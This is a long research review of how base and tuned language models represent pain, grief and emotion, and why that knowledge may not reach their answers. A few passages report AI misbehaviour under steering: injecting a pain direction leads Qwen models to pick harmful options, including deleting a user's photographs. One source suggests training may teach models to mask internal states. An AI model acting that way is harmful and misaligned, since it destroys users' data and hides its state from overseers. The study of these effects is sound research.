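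The model may instead be playing a stereotype. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that persona prompts tend to make models portray a group as outsiders do. This may happen with illness because a woman who writes to other people with back pain rarely introduces herself as "a 52-year-old woman with chronic back pain". Her readers already know why she is there. Case reports, charity appeals and magazine features do use such phrases, so a prompt that uses them may lead the model to portray patients as those sources do. Kang and colleagues note that a few traits fit many people, so they recommend setting the role with a long life story or samples of the person's own writing.

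A stereotype is easiest to detect over many replies. The researcher can ask the model to speak as ten women with back pain who lead different lives, and check whether all ten say they listen to their bodies. The researcher can also ask for columns in which a columnist imagines life with back pain. If people who have the condition can't tell these columns from the supposed first-person accounts, the persona prompt has probably produced only an outsider's view.

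Base models carry stereotypes too. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining text has its own biases and that which people it over- or under-represents is still an open question. First-hand accounts of pain come from people who were well enough to write and wanted to, and outsiders' descriptions may far outnumber them. So although a base model is the right comparison for finding out what tuning changed, replies need to be scored against real accounts to find out how well they reflect life with pain.

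If the model lacks the knowledge, a better role shouldn't help. But a model that ignores every prompt about the woman's life might fail for any of the three reasons, so a single persona prompt can't show which one applies. A series of prompts that gives more help at each step can better narrow down the reason.

### Four prompts, from a plain question to real excerpts

The question stays the same throughout, for example "What does long-term back pain change about an ordinary Saturday?"

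| Step | What the prompt adds | What a gain over the step before suggests | What else could explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Nothing | (starting point) | |
| Bare role | "Answer as a woman who has had back pain for nine years." | The Assistant's default voice was leaving out content | A stock figure that happens to fit |
| Detailed role | Her age, job, home, family and way of speaking, but no symptoms or habits | The bare role had called up a general figure | Good guesses from the details, such as stairs in a house with three floors |
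| Role with real excerpts | A page of her own writing | The model needed a voice to follow | Content copied or inferred from the page |

Longer prompts tend to produce longer answers, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an accurate detail. The researcher should therefore limit the length of answers or count accurate details per hundred words. As a decoy, the researcher can again use the woman who is losing her hearing, by writing a matching role for her and changing the question to fit.

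The excerpts need the most care, because the model may take the content of its answers from them. Comparing two sets of excerpts from the same writer can separate voice from content. One set is about her pain, and the other is her notes on choosing chairs for a café, with any mention of her back removed. A third version uses sample answers written by the model itself, as in TalkDep, which show it the format but contain no human testimony.

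The base model receives the same material as a plain-text interview that ends where the woman's answer should begin. In an invented result, 4% of the tuned model's answers to the plain question contain an accurate detail that the prompt did not supply. This rises to 9% with the bare role, 11% with the detailed role and 30% with the café notes, while the base model reaches 32% with the café notes. That would mean nearly all of the knowledge was still available and the tuned model mainly needed someone's voice to express it. If the tuned model instead reached only 12% with the café notes but 30% with the excerpts about pain, those excerpts probably supplied most of the content. The base model would not have needed them, since it reached 32% with the café notes.

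The tuned model may be worse at taking on any voice from a page of text, so the second result doesn't prove that tuning removed anything. To check this, the researcher can give both models the café notes and ask a neutral question: how would the woman furnish a waiting room? If the tuned model does as well as the base model on this question and worse only on questions about pain, the next step is to look in its activations for the information missing from its answers.

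## Looking for suffering in the model's internal activations

A tuned model that writes blandly about back pain may still represent internally, when it reads the kettle account, that the writer is in pain. Its activations might show this even if its replies don't. Researchers have compared the activations of base and tuned models on texts about pain, grief and other emotions, and both kinds of model usually distinguish these texts from neutral ones about equally well. Most of the texts are single sentences or short scenes that a researcher or a language model wrote for these studies. The results are therefore about how well models recognize pain and emotion, and have little to do with the details people give when they describe living with an illness.

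### How researchers find a direction

For each token, a language model holds a list of numbers called activations, and each layer reads this list and adds to its values. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. By the later layers, the list at the last token of a letter reflects much of what the letter says. A single number rarely stands for something like pain, so researchers look for a combination of numbers that does.

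A linear probe is one such combination. The researcher records the activations at one layer for a set of texts labelled "painful" or "neutral". A fitting procedure then chooses a weight for each activation, and a constant *b*, so that the formula

*p*(painful) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w**·**h** + *b*)</sup>)

gives values near 1 for painful texts and near 0 for neutral ones. Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, and **w**·**h** means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With 4,096 weights and two hundred texts, a probe can separate the texts it was fitted on almost perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its success on new texts counts.

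A difference-of-means direction, such as the pain direction described at the start, needs no fitting. It is the average of the activations over the painful texts *P* minus their average over the control texts *C*:

**v** = (1/|*P*|) Σ<sub>*P*</sub> **h** − (1/|*C*|) Σ<sub>*C*</sub> **h**

The score of a new text is **v**·**h**. The direction **v** includes every average difference between the two sets, so if the painful texts are also longer or sadder than the controls, the score will partly measure length or sadness. The meaning of the direction therefore depends largely on the choice of controls.

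This example uses invented figures for a model with only two activations per text. In the base model, the pain texts average (5, 2) and the controls average (2, 1), so the direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 1). A text with activations (4, 1) scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13.

| Text | Base activations | Base score | Tuned activations | Tuned score, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
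| Pain A | (4, 1) | 13 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| Pain B | (5, 3) | 18 | (2, 3) | 9 |
| Pain C | (6, 2) | 20 | (3, 2) | 11 |
| Control D | (1, 2) | 5 | (−2, 2) | −4 |
| Control E | (2, 0) | 6 | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Control F | (3, 1) | 10 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In this example, tuning lowers the first activation by 3 in every text. Every pain text still scores above every control, so the AUROC is 1 in both models. But the cut-off halfway between the base model's average scores for pain texts and controls is 12, and no text reaches 12 in the tuned model. A researcher who kept that cut-off would conclude that the tuned model no longer represents pain. It therefore matters whether a study measured how well the texts separate or how high they score.

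### Recognising grief without the word

A probe that finds sadness in "I was devastated" may be detecting only the word "devastated". Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that earlier studies of emotion in language models could not rule this out because their texts contained emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short vignettes that convey an emotion only through what happens. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a man's photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. The vignettes cover eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. For grief, these are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts describe similar situations without emotional content.

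Like the kettle account, these vignettes leave the reader to infer the feeling, so Keeman's results are among the closest published evidence on recognising suffering that a text does not name. He trained separate probes for three base models and their tuned versions:

| Model | Emotional or neutral, base and tuned | Which of eight emotions, base | Which of eight emotions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
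| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.987 |

These are AUROC values. On 80 texts that did contain emotion words, all six models scored at least 0.999 at naming the emotion. Keeman concludes that models develop the ability in pretraining and that tuning preserves it. The tuned model did slightly worse than its base model in all three pairs, but for Llama 3 8B the difference is well within the margin of error.

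The vignettes are more vivid than the neutral texts, so the probe could have been detecting vividness rather than emotion. To test this, Keeman wrote 24 neutral stories with as much sensory detail as the vignettes and similar length and sentence structure. On average, the probe gave these stories a 0.04 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes, which is convincing evidence that it wasn't just detecting vividness.

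Single words may still have helped the probes. Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion, which would catch "grief" but probably not "urn". The probes also reached their top scores within the first 9% to 38% of the layers, as one would expect if fairly simple cues were enough. Tagliabue and colleagues used a word-embedding baseline for pain, and the same baseline would show how much of Keeman's result comes from individual words.

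Keeman's detection test is good evidence that tuning did not remove the ability to tell an emotional scene from a neutral one, but because the scores are perfect, the test could miss a considerable weakening. In the two-number example, every pain text could lose two points and the AUROC would still be 1. Keeman also wrote all the vignettes himself, without a panel of readers to confirm which emotion each one conveys.

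A more important limit for assistants is that Keeman's prompts asked the model to classify the emotion, and he read the activations at the colon where its answer would begin. He suggests that a crisis service could use this ability to notice distress that a user avoids naming. But users in distress don't ask the model to classify their emotions, and it may register some emotions only when asked.

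### Changes in how emotions are arranged

Two models can separate emotions equally well and still arrange them differently. Keeman measured whether the activations grouped texts by emotion or by whether they contained emotion words. He used the silhouette score, which is higher when texts lie closer to their own group than to other groups.

| Model | Grouping by emotion | Grouping by wording | Stronger grouping |
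|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.044 | 0.117 | Wording |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.091 | 0.066 | Emotion |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.089 | 0.072 | Emotion |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 0.038 | 0.133 | Wording |

Tuning brought named and unnamed grief closer together in Llama but moved them further apart in Gemma. If the Gemma pattern is real, a tuned model could treat "I am grieving" and the table set for two as rather different inputs, even though a probe detects emotion in both. Its replies to the two might then differ more than a base model's would.

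That is still a hypothesis. All the silhouette scores are low, and Keeman had only four vignettes for each emotion in each situation. He also tested whether vignettes about the same emotion resemble one another across situations, but he estimated that these tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size he observed. None of the 48 results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Grief came closest in two of the models.

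### A direction for pain

Tagliabue and colleagues built a direction for pain itself from 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain in a broad sense: bodily pain, loss, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other five, the controls, describe fear, other negative emotions such as anger, bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The researchers added "I feel:" after each sentence and read the activations at the colon. They then removed from the direction the main ways the control sentences differ from one another, so that ordinary variation between texts would affect the score less.

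On freely worded sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00 across the 25 models. When the researchers selected the layer on one set of sentences and tested the direction on another, the range was 0.91 to 1.00. A stricter set, in which the sentences follow a template and differ by only a word or two, gave 0.87 to 0.98. Scores were similar for base and tuned models, and for models with 2 billion and 72 billion parameters. Tagliabue and colleagues infer that models learn the direction in pretraining. As with Keeman's vignettes, scores this close to 1 make a partial loss hard to detect.

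They also tested what else the direction might be measuring. One set of sentences describes injuries but states that the person feels no pain. These scored between −0.4 and +0.3 in standardised units, compared with +0.7 to +0.9 for the pain sentences. In every model, the injury sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the other controls, so the direction partly tracks injury.

Fear and sadness are harder to rule out. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The original pain direction was most similar to sadness, at 0.38. Its similarity to fear was only 0.12, partly because the researchers had subtracted fear sentences, among other controls, to make the pain direction. When they used only neutral sentences as controls for both directions, the similarity to fear rose to 0.58, and the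 similarity to other negative emotions rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

The texts described earlier that vary pain and mood separately would help show what the direction tracks. If the woman's distressed letter about her son scores higher than the calm account of the kettle, the direction probably tracks distress.

Sentences about someone else's pain were almost as easy to separate from controls as first-person ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, but they scored closer to zero. In conversation, the direction did not respond to a user's suffering at all, as the earlier figures show. To test whether wording explained this, Tagliabue and colleagues took conversations in which a user insults the model and rewrote them so that the user directs the same insults at themselves. Average scores for the different types of insult ranged from +0.25 to +0.70 before the change and from −0.15 to +0.19 after it.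 The score therefore depends on the target of the insult as well as the wording.

Adding this direction to the activations also makes models write about worthlessness and failure, and makes fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models choose harmful options more often. For a test of human accounts, though, a direction built only from bodily pain would suit the kettle account better than this one, which averages back pain with humiliation and failure.

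### What post-training raised and lowered in Claude

Tagliabue and colleagues read the activations just before the model replies, and these may reflect the coming reply more than the user. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low score in conversation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to represent the user's pain.

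The researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its 1,200 stories, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral texts. This produced one "emotion vector" per word, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

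Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to meaning by changing only a number in a prompt. In one example, the user says they have taken X milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Because the words stayed the same, emotional vocabulary can't explain the change. The prompt also doesn't ask the model to name an emotion, so this test complements Keeman's.

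They then compared readings at the end of a user's message with readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. They chose messages where a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). Readings at the colon predicted the tone of the reply better than readings at the end of the message (0.87 against 0.59). A researcher who wants to know whether a model has registered the pain in the kettle account should therefore read the activations both at the end of the account and just before the reply.

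Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude only at the colon, using the same vectors for both. The prompts included neutral questions and emotionally difficult ones:

| Prompts | Vectors that post-training made more active | Vectors that it made less active |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy, sad | Playful, exuberant, spiteful, enthusiastic, obstinate |
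| A user has cut off family and friends and relies on the chatbot | Listless, droopy, sullen | Smug, jealous, delighted |
| A user praises the model extravagantly | Brooding, sullen, gloomy | Jubilant, exuberant, ecstatic |

Readings from before and after post-training correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on difficult ones. The changes correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt, so post-training seems to have applied much the same shift to both rather than a special one for painful subjects. For the isolated user, "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active before and after post-training, though the post-trained version's reply expressed concern more directly.

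These shifts describe the tone the Assistant is about to take. They don't show what happened to the model's knowledge of sadness, although they do show that a restrained manner can go together with a more active "sad" vector. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, says that the vectors come from pretraining and that post-training shapes when they become active. It also warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the representations in place and teach the model to mask them, but the comparison of the two versions didn't test this conjecture.

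The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions of the model. If post-training had changed how the model represents grief, the old vector might give a lower reading even though the model still had the information. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure such changes, and outside researchers can't easily do so because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### A preregistered comparison in Gemma

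*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to models that anyone can download. Hollowell computed separate vectors for the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters to see whether tuning had changed how the emotions were arranged. All six models processed the same 205,200 stories, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Before collecting the data, Hollowell registered his measures, his predictions and, for most measures, a "floor", the smallest change he would treat as meaningful.

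In all six models, the main axis along which the emotions differ runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant. A weaker axis follows intensity. The table gives the change from base to tuned model, averaged over the three sizes:

| Measure at the layer two-thirds of the way through | Change with tuning | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the main axis with human ratings of pleasantness | +0.056 | 0.15 |
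| Correlation of the weaker axis with human ratings of intensity | −0.083 | 0.15 |
| Share of the variation on the main axis, percentage points | +0.04 | 1.0 |
| Share of the variation on the weaker axis, percentage points | −0.32 | 1.0 |
| Similarity of nine pairs of neighbouring emotions | +0.002 | 0.03 |

At this layer, none of the registered measures that had a floor exceeded it. A separate measure of how stable the arrangement is across the later layers exceeded its floor, but Hollowell traced this to the final layer of the largest base model.

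Tuning may still have caused changes that stayed within the floors. Hollowell predicted that tuning would strengthen the link with intensity, but tuning weakened it at all three model sizes. He also acknowledges that the floors for the correlations were stricter than necessary. A later analysis, which he had not preregistered, found small but consistent shifts in these correlations. The study is good evidence against a large reorganisation of emotions in Gemma 2, and weaker evidence against a small one.

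Some emotions moved much more than others. Hollowell aligned the two main axes of each base model with those of its tuned version and measured how far each of the 171 emotions had moved. At every model size, "regretful" was among the five that moved most, "guilty" among the top six and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. "Vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved most in the largest model, but not in the smaller ones. The full rankings of the smallest and largest models were similar, with a correlation of 0.81.

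This ranking was exploratory, and nobody has explained it. Hollowell tested whether tuning particularly displaces emotions such as guilt and shame and found no detectable effect, though the test included only seven such emotions. The measure also records only where an emotion lies relative to the others, so displacement doesn't show that the emotion has been lost. Guilt would still be a sensible subject for tests of testimony, because people who are ill often write about feeling like a burden. The woman in the kettle account pushes things under the sofa with her foot so that nobody sees she can't pick them up.

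Hollowell also measured how active the vectors were on neutral dialogues. In the largest Gemma model, tuning lowered "nostalgic", "guilty", "sympathetic" and "reflective", among others, and raised "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and "anxious". In Claude, post-training had raised "reflective". The shifts in the two models were at most weakly related, though the prompts and the position at which activations were read also differed. So far, there is no sign that tuning has a typical emotional effect that researchers could assume in an untested model.

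One of his checks shows that near-perfect agreement between a base and a tuned model can come almost entirely from what all the texts share. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the base and tuned readings on neutral dialogues correlated at 0.9993. After he subtracted each model's average activation, which is common to all the dialogues, the correlation fell to −0.12. In the other two model sizes, it stayed high, at 0.83 and 0.95.

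In *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), Reichman, Avsian and Heck examined base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2. They first used artificial sentences to locate emotions in the models' activations, then tested whether the emotions kept the same relative positions when the models processed human writing from eight collections. In Hollowell's summary, the tuned models reproduced the positions more closely overall, but distorted the distances between neighbouring emotions more. The order of emotions along the main axes mostly survived tuning. If the distortion extends to testimony, a tuned model might keep grief well apart from joy but place it too near to, or too far from, loneliness or regret. Small differences between feelings like these are much of what one bereaved person's account adds to another's.

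### What a probe leaves open

Telling grief from rage takes far less knowledge than predicting what a bereaved person would say. The widow in Keeman's vignette might keep paying her husband's phone bill so that she can ring his voicemail. A model could recognise her grief perfectly and still never produce a detail like that. Similarly, a probe that finds pain in the kettle account shows that the model has detected that something is wrong, but not that it can make sense of why she told the doctor "four".

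Some of the structure that probes find may require very little processing. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the fixed numbers that each Gemma model stores for every token, before any layer has run. The main axis of these vectors already correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48 to 0.51. In another check, he split the story topics into two halves and described each emotion only by the words in its stories. These descriptions matched about 88% of the emotions to their counterparts in the other half, even without the emotion names. A tuned model could therefore keep all of this structure and still have lost much of what it learned from patients.

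A probe can also score well without detecting what it was trained to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained one on dialogues to identify a speaker's underlying emotion, including emotions the speaker was hiding. On new dialogues of the same kind, it identified the hidden emotion out of 15 possibilities 76% of the time. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. A probe for suffering should therefore be tested on accounts from a different source than its training data.

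Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In the study of AI-written text described at the start, models represented the relevant information and still answered wrongly. Keeman tried to test whether the model uses such information by copying activations from one text into the processing of another and checking whether the model's answer changed to match the first text. With his vignettes, the answer changed this way in 45% to 63% of cases, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, so the activations influence which emotion the model names.

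Another of his results is hard to interpret. He copied activations from texts with emotion words into vignettes about a different emotion, and counted all 17 attempts as successes. He concludes that the copied activations carry only a general signal that something emotional is going on, which helps the model name the vignette's own emotion. But he defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text, so success in all 17 attempts would suggest that the specific emotion was copied too.

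### A probe for the details of an account

Researchers could train a probe on the content of testimony instead of its emotion. The kettle account says that after a good day the woman is "worse until Thursday". Changing "worse" to "better" alters only one word but makes the account a much less realistic description of living with a bad back. With the writers' consent, people who have the condition could make one such change in each of several hundred real accounts. Researchers would then train the probe to distinguish the originals from the altered versions, and test it on writers who were not in the training data. Similar changes to neutral texts would show how much of the probe's success comes from detecting odd sentences.

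The published studies suggest using two probes on the tuned model. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to both versions of Claude, while Keeman trained a new probe for each model. The first approach tests whether the information is still in its old form, and the second whether it is there in any form that a linear probe can read. With invented AUROC values, the possible results look like this:

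| Base model's probe on the base model | The same probe on the tuned model | New probe on the tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | The information is there in much the same form |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 | Tuning reorganised it |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 | It is weaker, or a linear probe can no longer read it |
| 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | The base model may never have learned it |

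Because scores around 0.80 are well below the maximum, this test could detect a partial loss that Keeman's would miss. It should be run at several layers, since tuning may have moved the information from one layer to another. Static word embeddings should score close to 0.5 on the same texts. If they score 0.75, the people who altered the accounts probably gave the answer away through their choice of words.

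Suppose the new probe does as well on the tuned model as on the base model, but the letters the tuned model writes never mention a bad day after a good one. The information is then present when the model reads, and the researcher has to find where it is lost before the model answers.

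## Finding out why represented content does not reach the answer

The readout is the step that turns information in a model's activations into an answer. Two models can represent the same letter equally well and still answer differently because their readouts differ. A probe can't detect this difference because it is a separate classifier with its own readout.

Suppose a researcher gives a model the kettle account and then asks, "Does it hurt this woman to bend? Answer yes or no. Answer:". The model computes activations at every position in this prompt and produces its reply from those at the last position. Attention lets each position use information from earlier positions but not later ones. Anything the model computes at "push it under the sofa with my foot" must therefore reach the reply through the positions after the account, including the last. Tuning could change the activations within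 the account, what later positions take from them, or how the model uses that information at the last position.

### Three ways to locate a change

The first method is to apply a probe trained on the base model to the tuned one, as in the two-probe test for testimony, but at both the letter and the last position in the prompt. If the probe still works at the letter but fails at the last position, tuning has left the letter's representation mostly unchanged and has changed the representation at the last position, where the answer forms.

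Researchers can also join the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, a method called model stitching. This works because both models started from the same weights, so the upper layers of one can usually process what the lower layers of the other produce. If the base model answers well and the tuned model answers badly, researchers can replace the tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's. If its answers improve, the changes in those layers contribute to the problem.

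Activation swapping, or activation patching, leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher runs both models on the same prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaces one model's activations at chosen positions with the other's. The patched model then runs its own remaining layers. Swapping only the activations at the letter tests whether the models represent the letter differently. Swapping those after the letter tests whether the difference has moved to the question and the answer.

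### Models that misjudge who wrote a text

*Represented but misread*, the study of AI-written text mentioned earlier, combines all three methods. The psychologist Jochen Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, on three sets of German texts: students' chat messages, articles from a local newspaper, and summaries of textbook chapters. Each set also contained AI-written counterparts. He asked each model whether a human or an AI had written each text, and scored the model by the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers.

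He measured how well the scores separate the two kinds of text with d′ ("d prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology. It can be calculated from the AUROC:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUROC of 0.92 gives 2. A negative d′ means the scores tend to put the texts in the wrong order.

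This measure, d′, separates reluctance from misreading, which also matters for suffering. A cautious assistant might always answer "no" when asked whether a writer is in pain, yet still give "yes" a higher probability for letters from people who are in pain. Its d′ would be high, and caution would only affect its threshold for answering "yes". Caution can't make d′ negative, because it lowers the probability of "yes" for all letters alike.

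Laubrock's probes separated human from AI texts well, with median d′ values of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so telling the texts apart required no deep understanding. Yet the models' answers were often near or below chance. On the same plain prompt, the tuned model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and d′ fell by 0.34 on average. A drop of that size would take a model from chance to an AUROC of about 0.4. On the textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68, which corresponds to a drop in AUROC from 0.88 to 0.68.

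The average fall was similar with two other prompts, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompts. A study of testimony that uses only one question could therefore easily get the wrong result for a particular model.

When Laubrock moved probes between base and tuned models, they lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at the text positions. Many of these probes were already at their maximum score, which could have hidden small changes, but scores on the chats had more room to fall and the largest loss there was 0.16. At the last position, the average loss for authorship was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. New probes trained on the tuned models recovered much of this loss, which suggests that tuning had reorganised the information, but they didn't always recover all of it. In Gemma 3 4B, a new probe at the last position scored 0.90 lower on the textbook summaries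 after tuning, so some information no longer reached the answer position in a form that a linear probe could detect.

### A change of readout that starts early

In Laubrock's joined models, the early layers were enough to restore or abolish discrimination on the textbook summaries, although one might expect a change of readout to sit in the last layers, just before the model outputs a word. Apertus 1.5, an open model with 32 layers, had a d′ of 0.43 on these summaries before tuning and −0.04 after training on example dialogues. Its d′ was 0.59 with the base model's first eight layers and the tuned model's other 24, and −0.50 with the reverse arrangement. On the chats, early base layers again undid the effect of tuning, but early tuned layers didn't reproduce it.

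The scores of 0.59 and −0.50 lie outside the range of the two original models, so joining parts of the models itself affects the scores. Replacing only the base model's first layer with the tuned model's first layer raised d′ to 0.73, better than either original. Laubrock found almost no such effects on a control task about general facts, but the models scored far above chance on that task, and small disturbances matter more when a model is close to guessing.

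Swapping activations between the base and tuned versions of Apertus at layer 16 located the difference between them at the positions after the text. Giving the base model the tuned model's activations for the text left its d′ at 0.43, while giving it the tuned activations for the positions after the text lowered its d′ to −0.42. Giving the tuned model the base model's activations for those later positions restored its d′ to 0.41. In the lower half of the network, the activations at the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

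These results fit together if tuning changed weights in the early layers and the effects reached the question and answer positions by the middle of the network. They also support the earlier caution about Chen and colleagues' new last layer, because developers' training may make a model guarded by changing much earlier layers.

### Tuning can also repair an answer

Post-training had the opposite effect on answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could perfectly tell true negated statements from false ones in every base model, but the base models' answers had a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After training on example dialogues, OLMo 2 reached 3.36 and Apertus reached 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly.

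A probe trained on simple statements that a city is in a country, none containing "not", ranked false negated statements above true ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. It was apparently detecting whether the city and the country belong together. A similar error could matter for testimony, because people in pain often write sentences like "I wouldn't say it hurts" or "I don't complain". A model may contain the information needed to interpret such a sentence and still answer as if the "not" were missing.

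Tuning corrected the same failure to a similar degree in OLMo 2 and Apertus, but it changed different parts of their processing. For each model, Laubrock inserted the tuned version's activations for the statement alone into the base version. In OLMo 2, this transferred up to 82% of the improvement, so tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement. In Apertus, it transferred at most 23%, and most of the change was in the positions after the statement.

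The examples used in tuning may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's example dialogues and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test this, he trained copies of OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary dialogues, adding about 2,000 authorship judgments on news articles to some of them. With correct labels, d′ reached 4.28 on new articles from the same source, 2.18 on the local newspaper and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. The features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chats, but the model applied them anyway. The training barely changed how the model represented the texts.

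The added examples show that a small amount of training can change a readout, although ordinary dialogues alone didn't reproduce the decline seen in the official model. A developer who used posts from a patients' forum to teach an assistant to recognise pain might get similarly mixed results. The model could become very good at forum posts and worse at letters like the kettle account, whose writer isn't addressing other patients and never uses their vocabulary.

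### Facts stay in place, while refusal is rebuilt

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, swapped activations to locate factual knowledge. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the model's run on the false one, one layer and position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "true". The resulting maps for Llama's base and fully tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

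That figure probably makes the match look closer than it is. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of the range to zero, so the maps match exactly wherever both had low values. The largest difference at a single point still reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the main locations, at the subject, the object and the last word, were the same in both maps.

Activations from the base model almost always worked when swapped into the tuned model, while those from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of facts still function after tuning, and that tuning adds new ones the base model can't use.

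Researchers also found that the direction separating true statements from false ones was similar before and after tuning, and they could use the base model's version to influence the tuned model. The direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which governs refusal, had changed. The tuned model's version worked in the base model, but the base model's version had little effect in the tuned model.

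If facts about illness behave like the facts about cities, and an assistant's guarded manner behaves like refusal, a developer could change the manner without changing the knowledge. This is only a guess, because sympathy differs from refusal and testimony contains more than facts, but the same methods could test it.

### Models that don't report an injected pain state

The readout can also fail at the position where the information is strongest. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction to the activations of tuned Llama and Qwen models during neutral tasks. He then asked each model whether its internal state had changed, with pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing as the options.

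This experiment concerns the model's own state, and the prompt contains no account of suffering for the model to understand. The experiment doesn't address whether that state involves any feeling. It is useful here because the researcher put the content into the activations himself, so he knows exactly what is there.

The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters almost never reported pain. Ferrara tested three model versions with three wordings and four strengths of the injected direction, and in 35 of these 36 combinations the models never reported pain. In the remaining combination, Llama reported it in 4 of 120 trials. Llama also did so in 3 of 120 trials when the direction was removed and it was given only the text it had written while the direction was active. This control tests whether a model could infer its state from its own gloomy words. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters named the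 pain in none of 2,880 trials. Leaving the direction on while the model answered made little difference at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, and at most 1.9% of reports named pain.

A probe at the position where the report begins distinguished pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for the two categories, so guessing gives 50%. From the altered text alone, the same kind of probe reached 58% to 77%. The injected direction also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen 32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction injected and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

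Ferrara then trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The training text was identical in all conditions, so the model could learn the right report only from its activations. After training, the 7B and 8B models named the state correctly every time on 40 new tasks. The 32B model did the same with the wording used in its training.

In a second experiment, Ferrara trained adapters on six directions, including pain and fear, and tested them on five others. Qwen's adapter named the new directions correctly in 0% to 6% of trials and called sadness "pain" every time. Llama's never named a new direction. The adapters seem to have learned labels for particular patterns rather than a general way to put activations into words. This is evidence against the view that the models could always have reported the state and the adapter merely let them.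 The same doubt would apply to a small adapter that taught a model to report pain in the kettle account.

The models' failure to report the state also doesn't seem to come only from a habit of denying feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues had released an adapter that removes this habit. With one wording of the question, it led Qwen 7B to report "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials, whether or not Ferrara had injected anything. The adapter changed the answers without making them more informative about pain. The study tested only tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the failure or whether the base models would have been just as unable to report the state.

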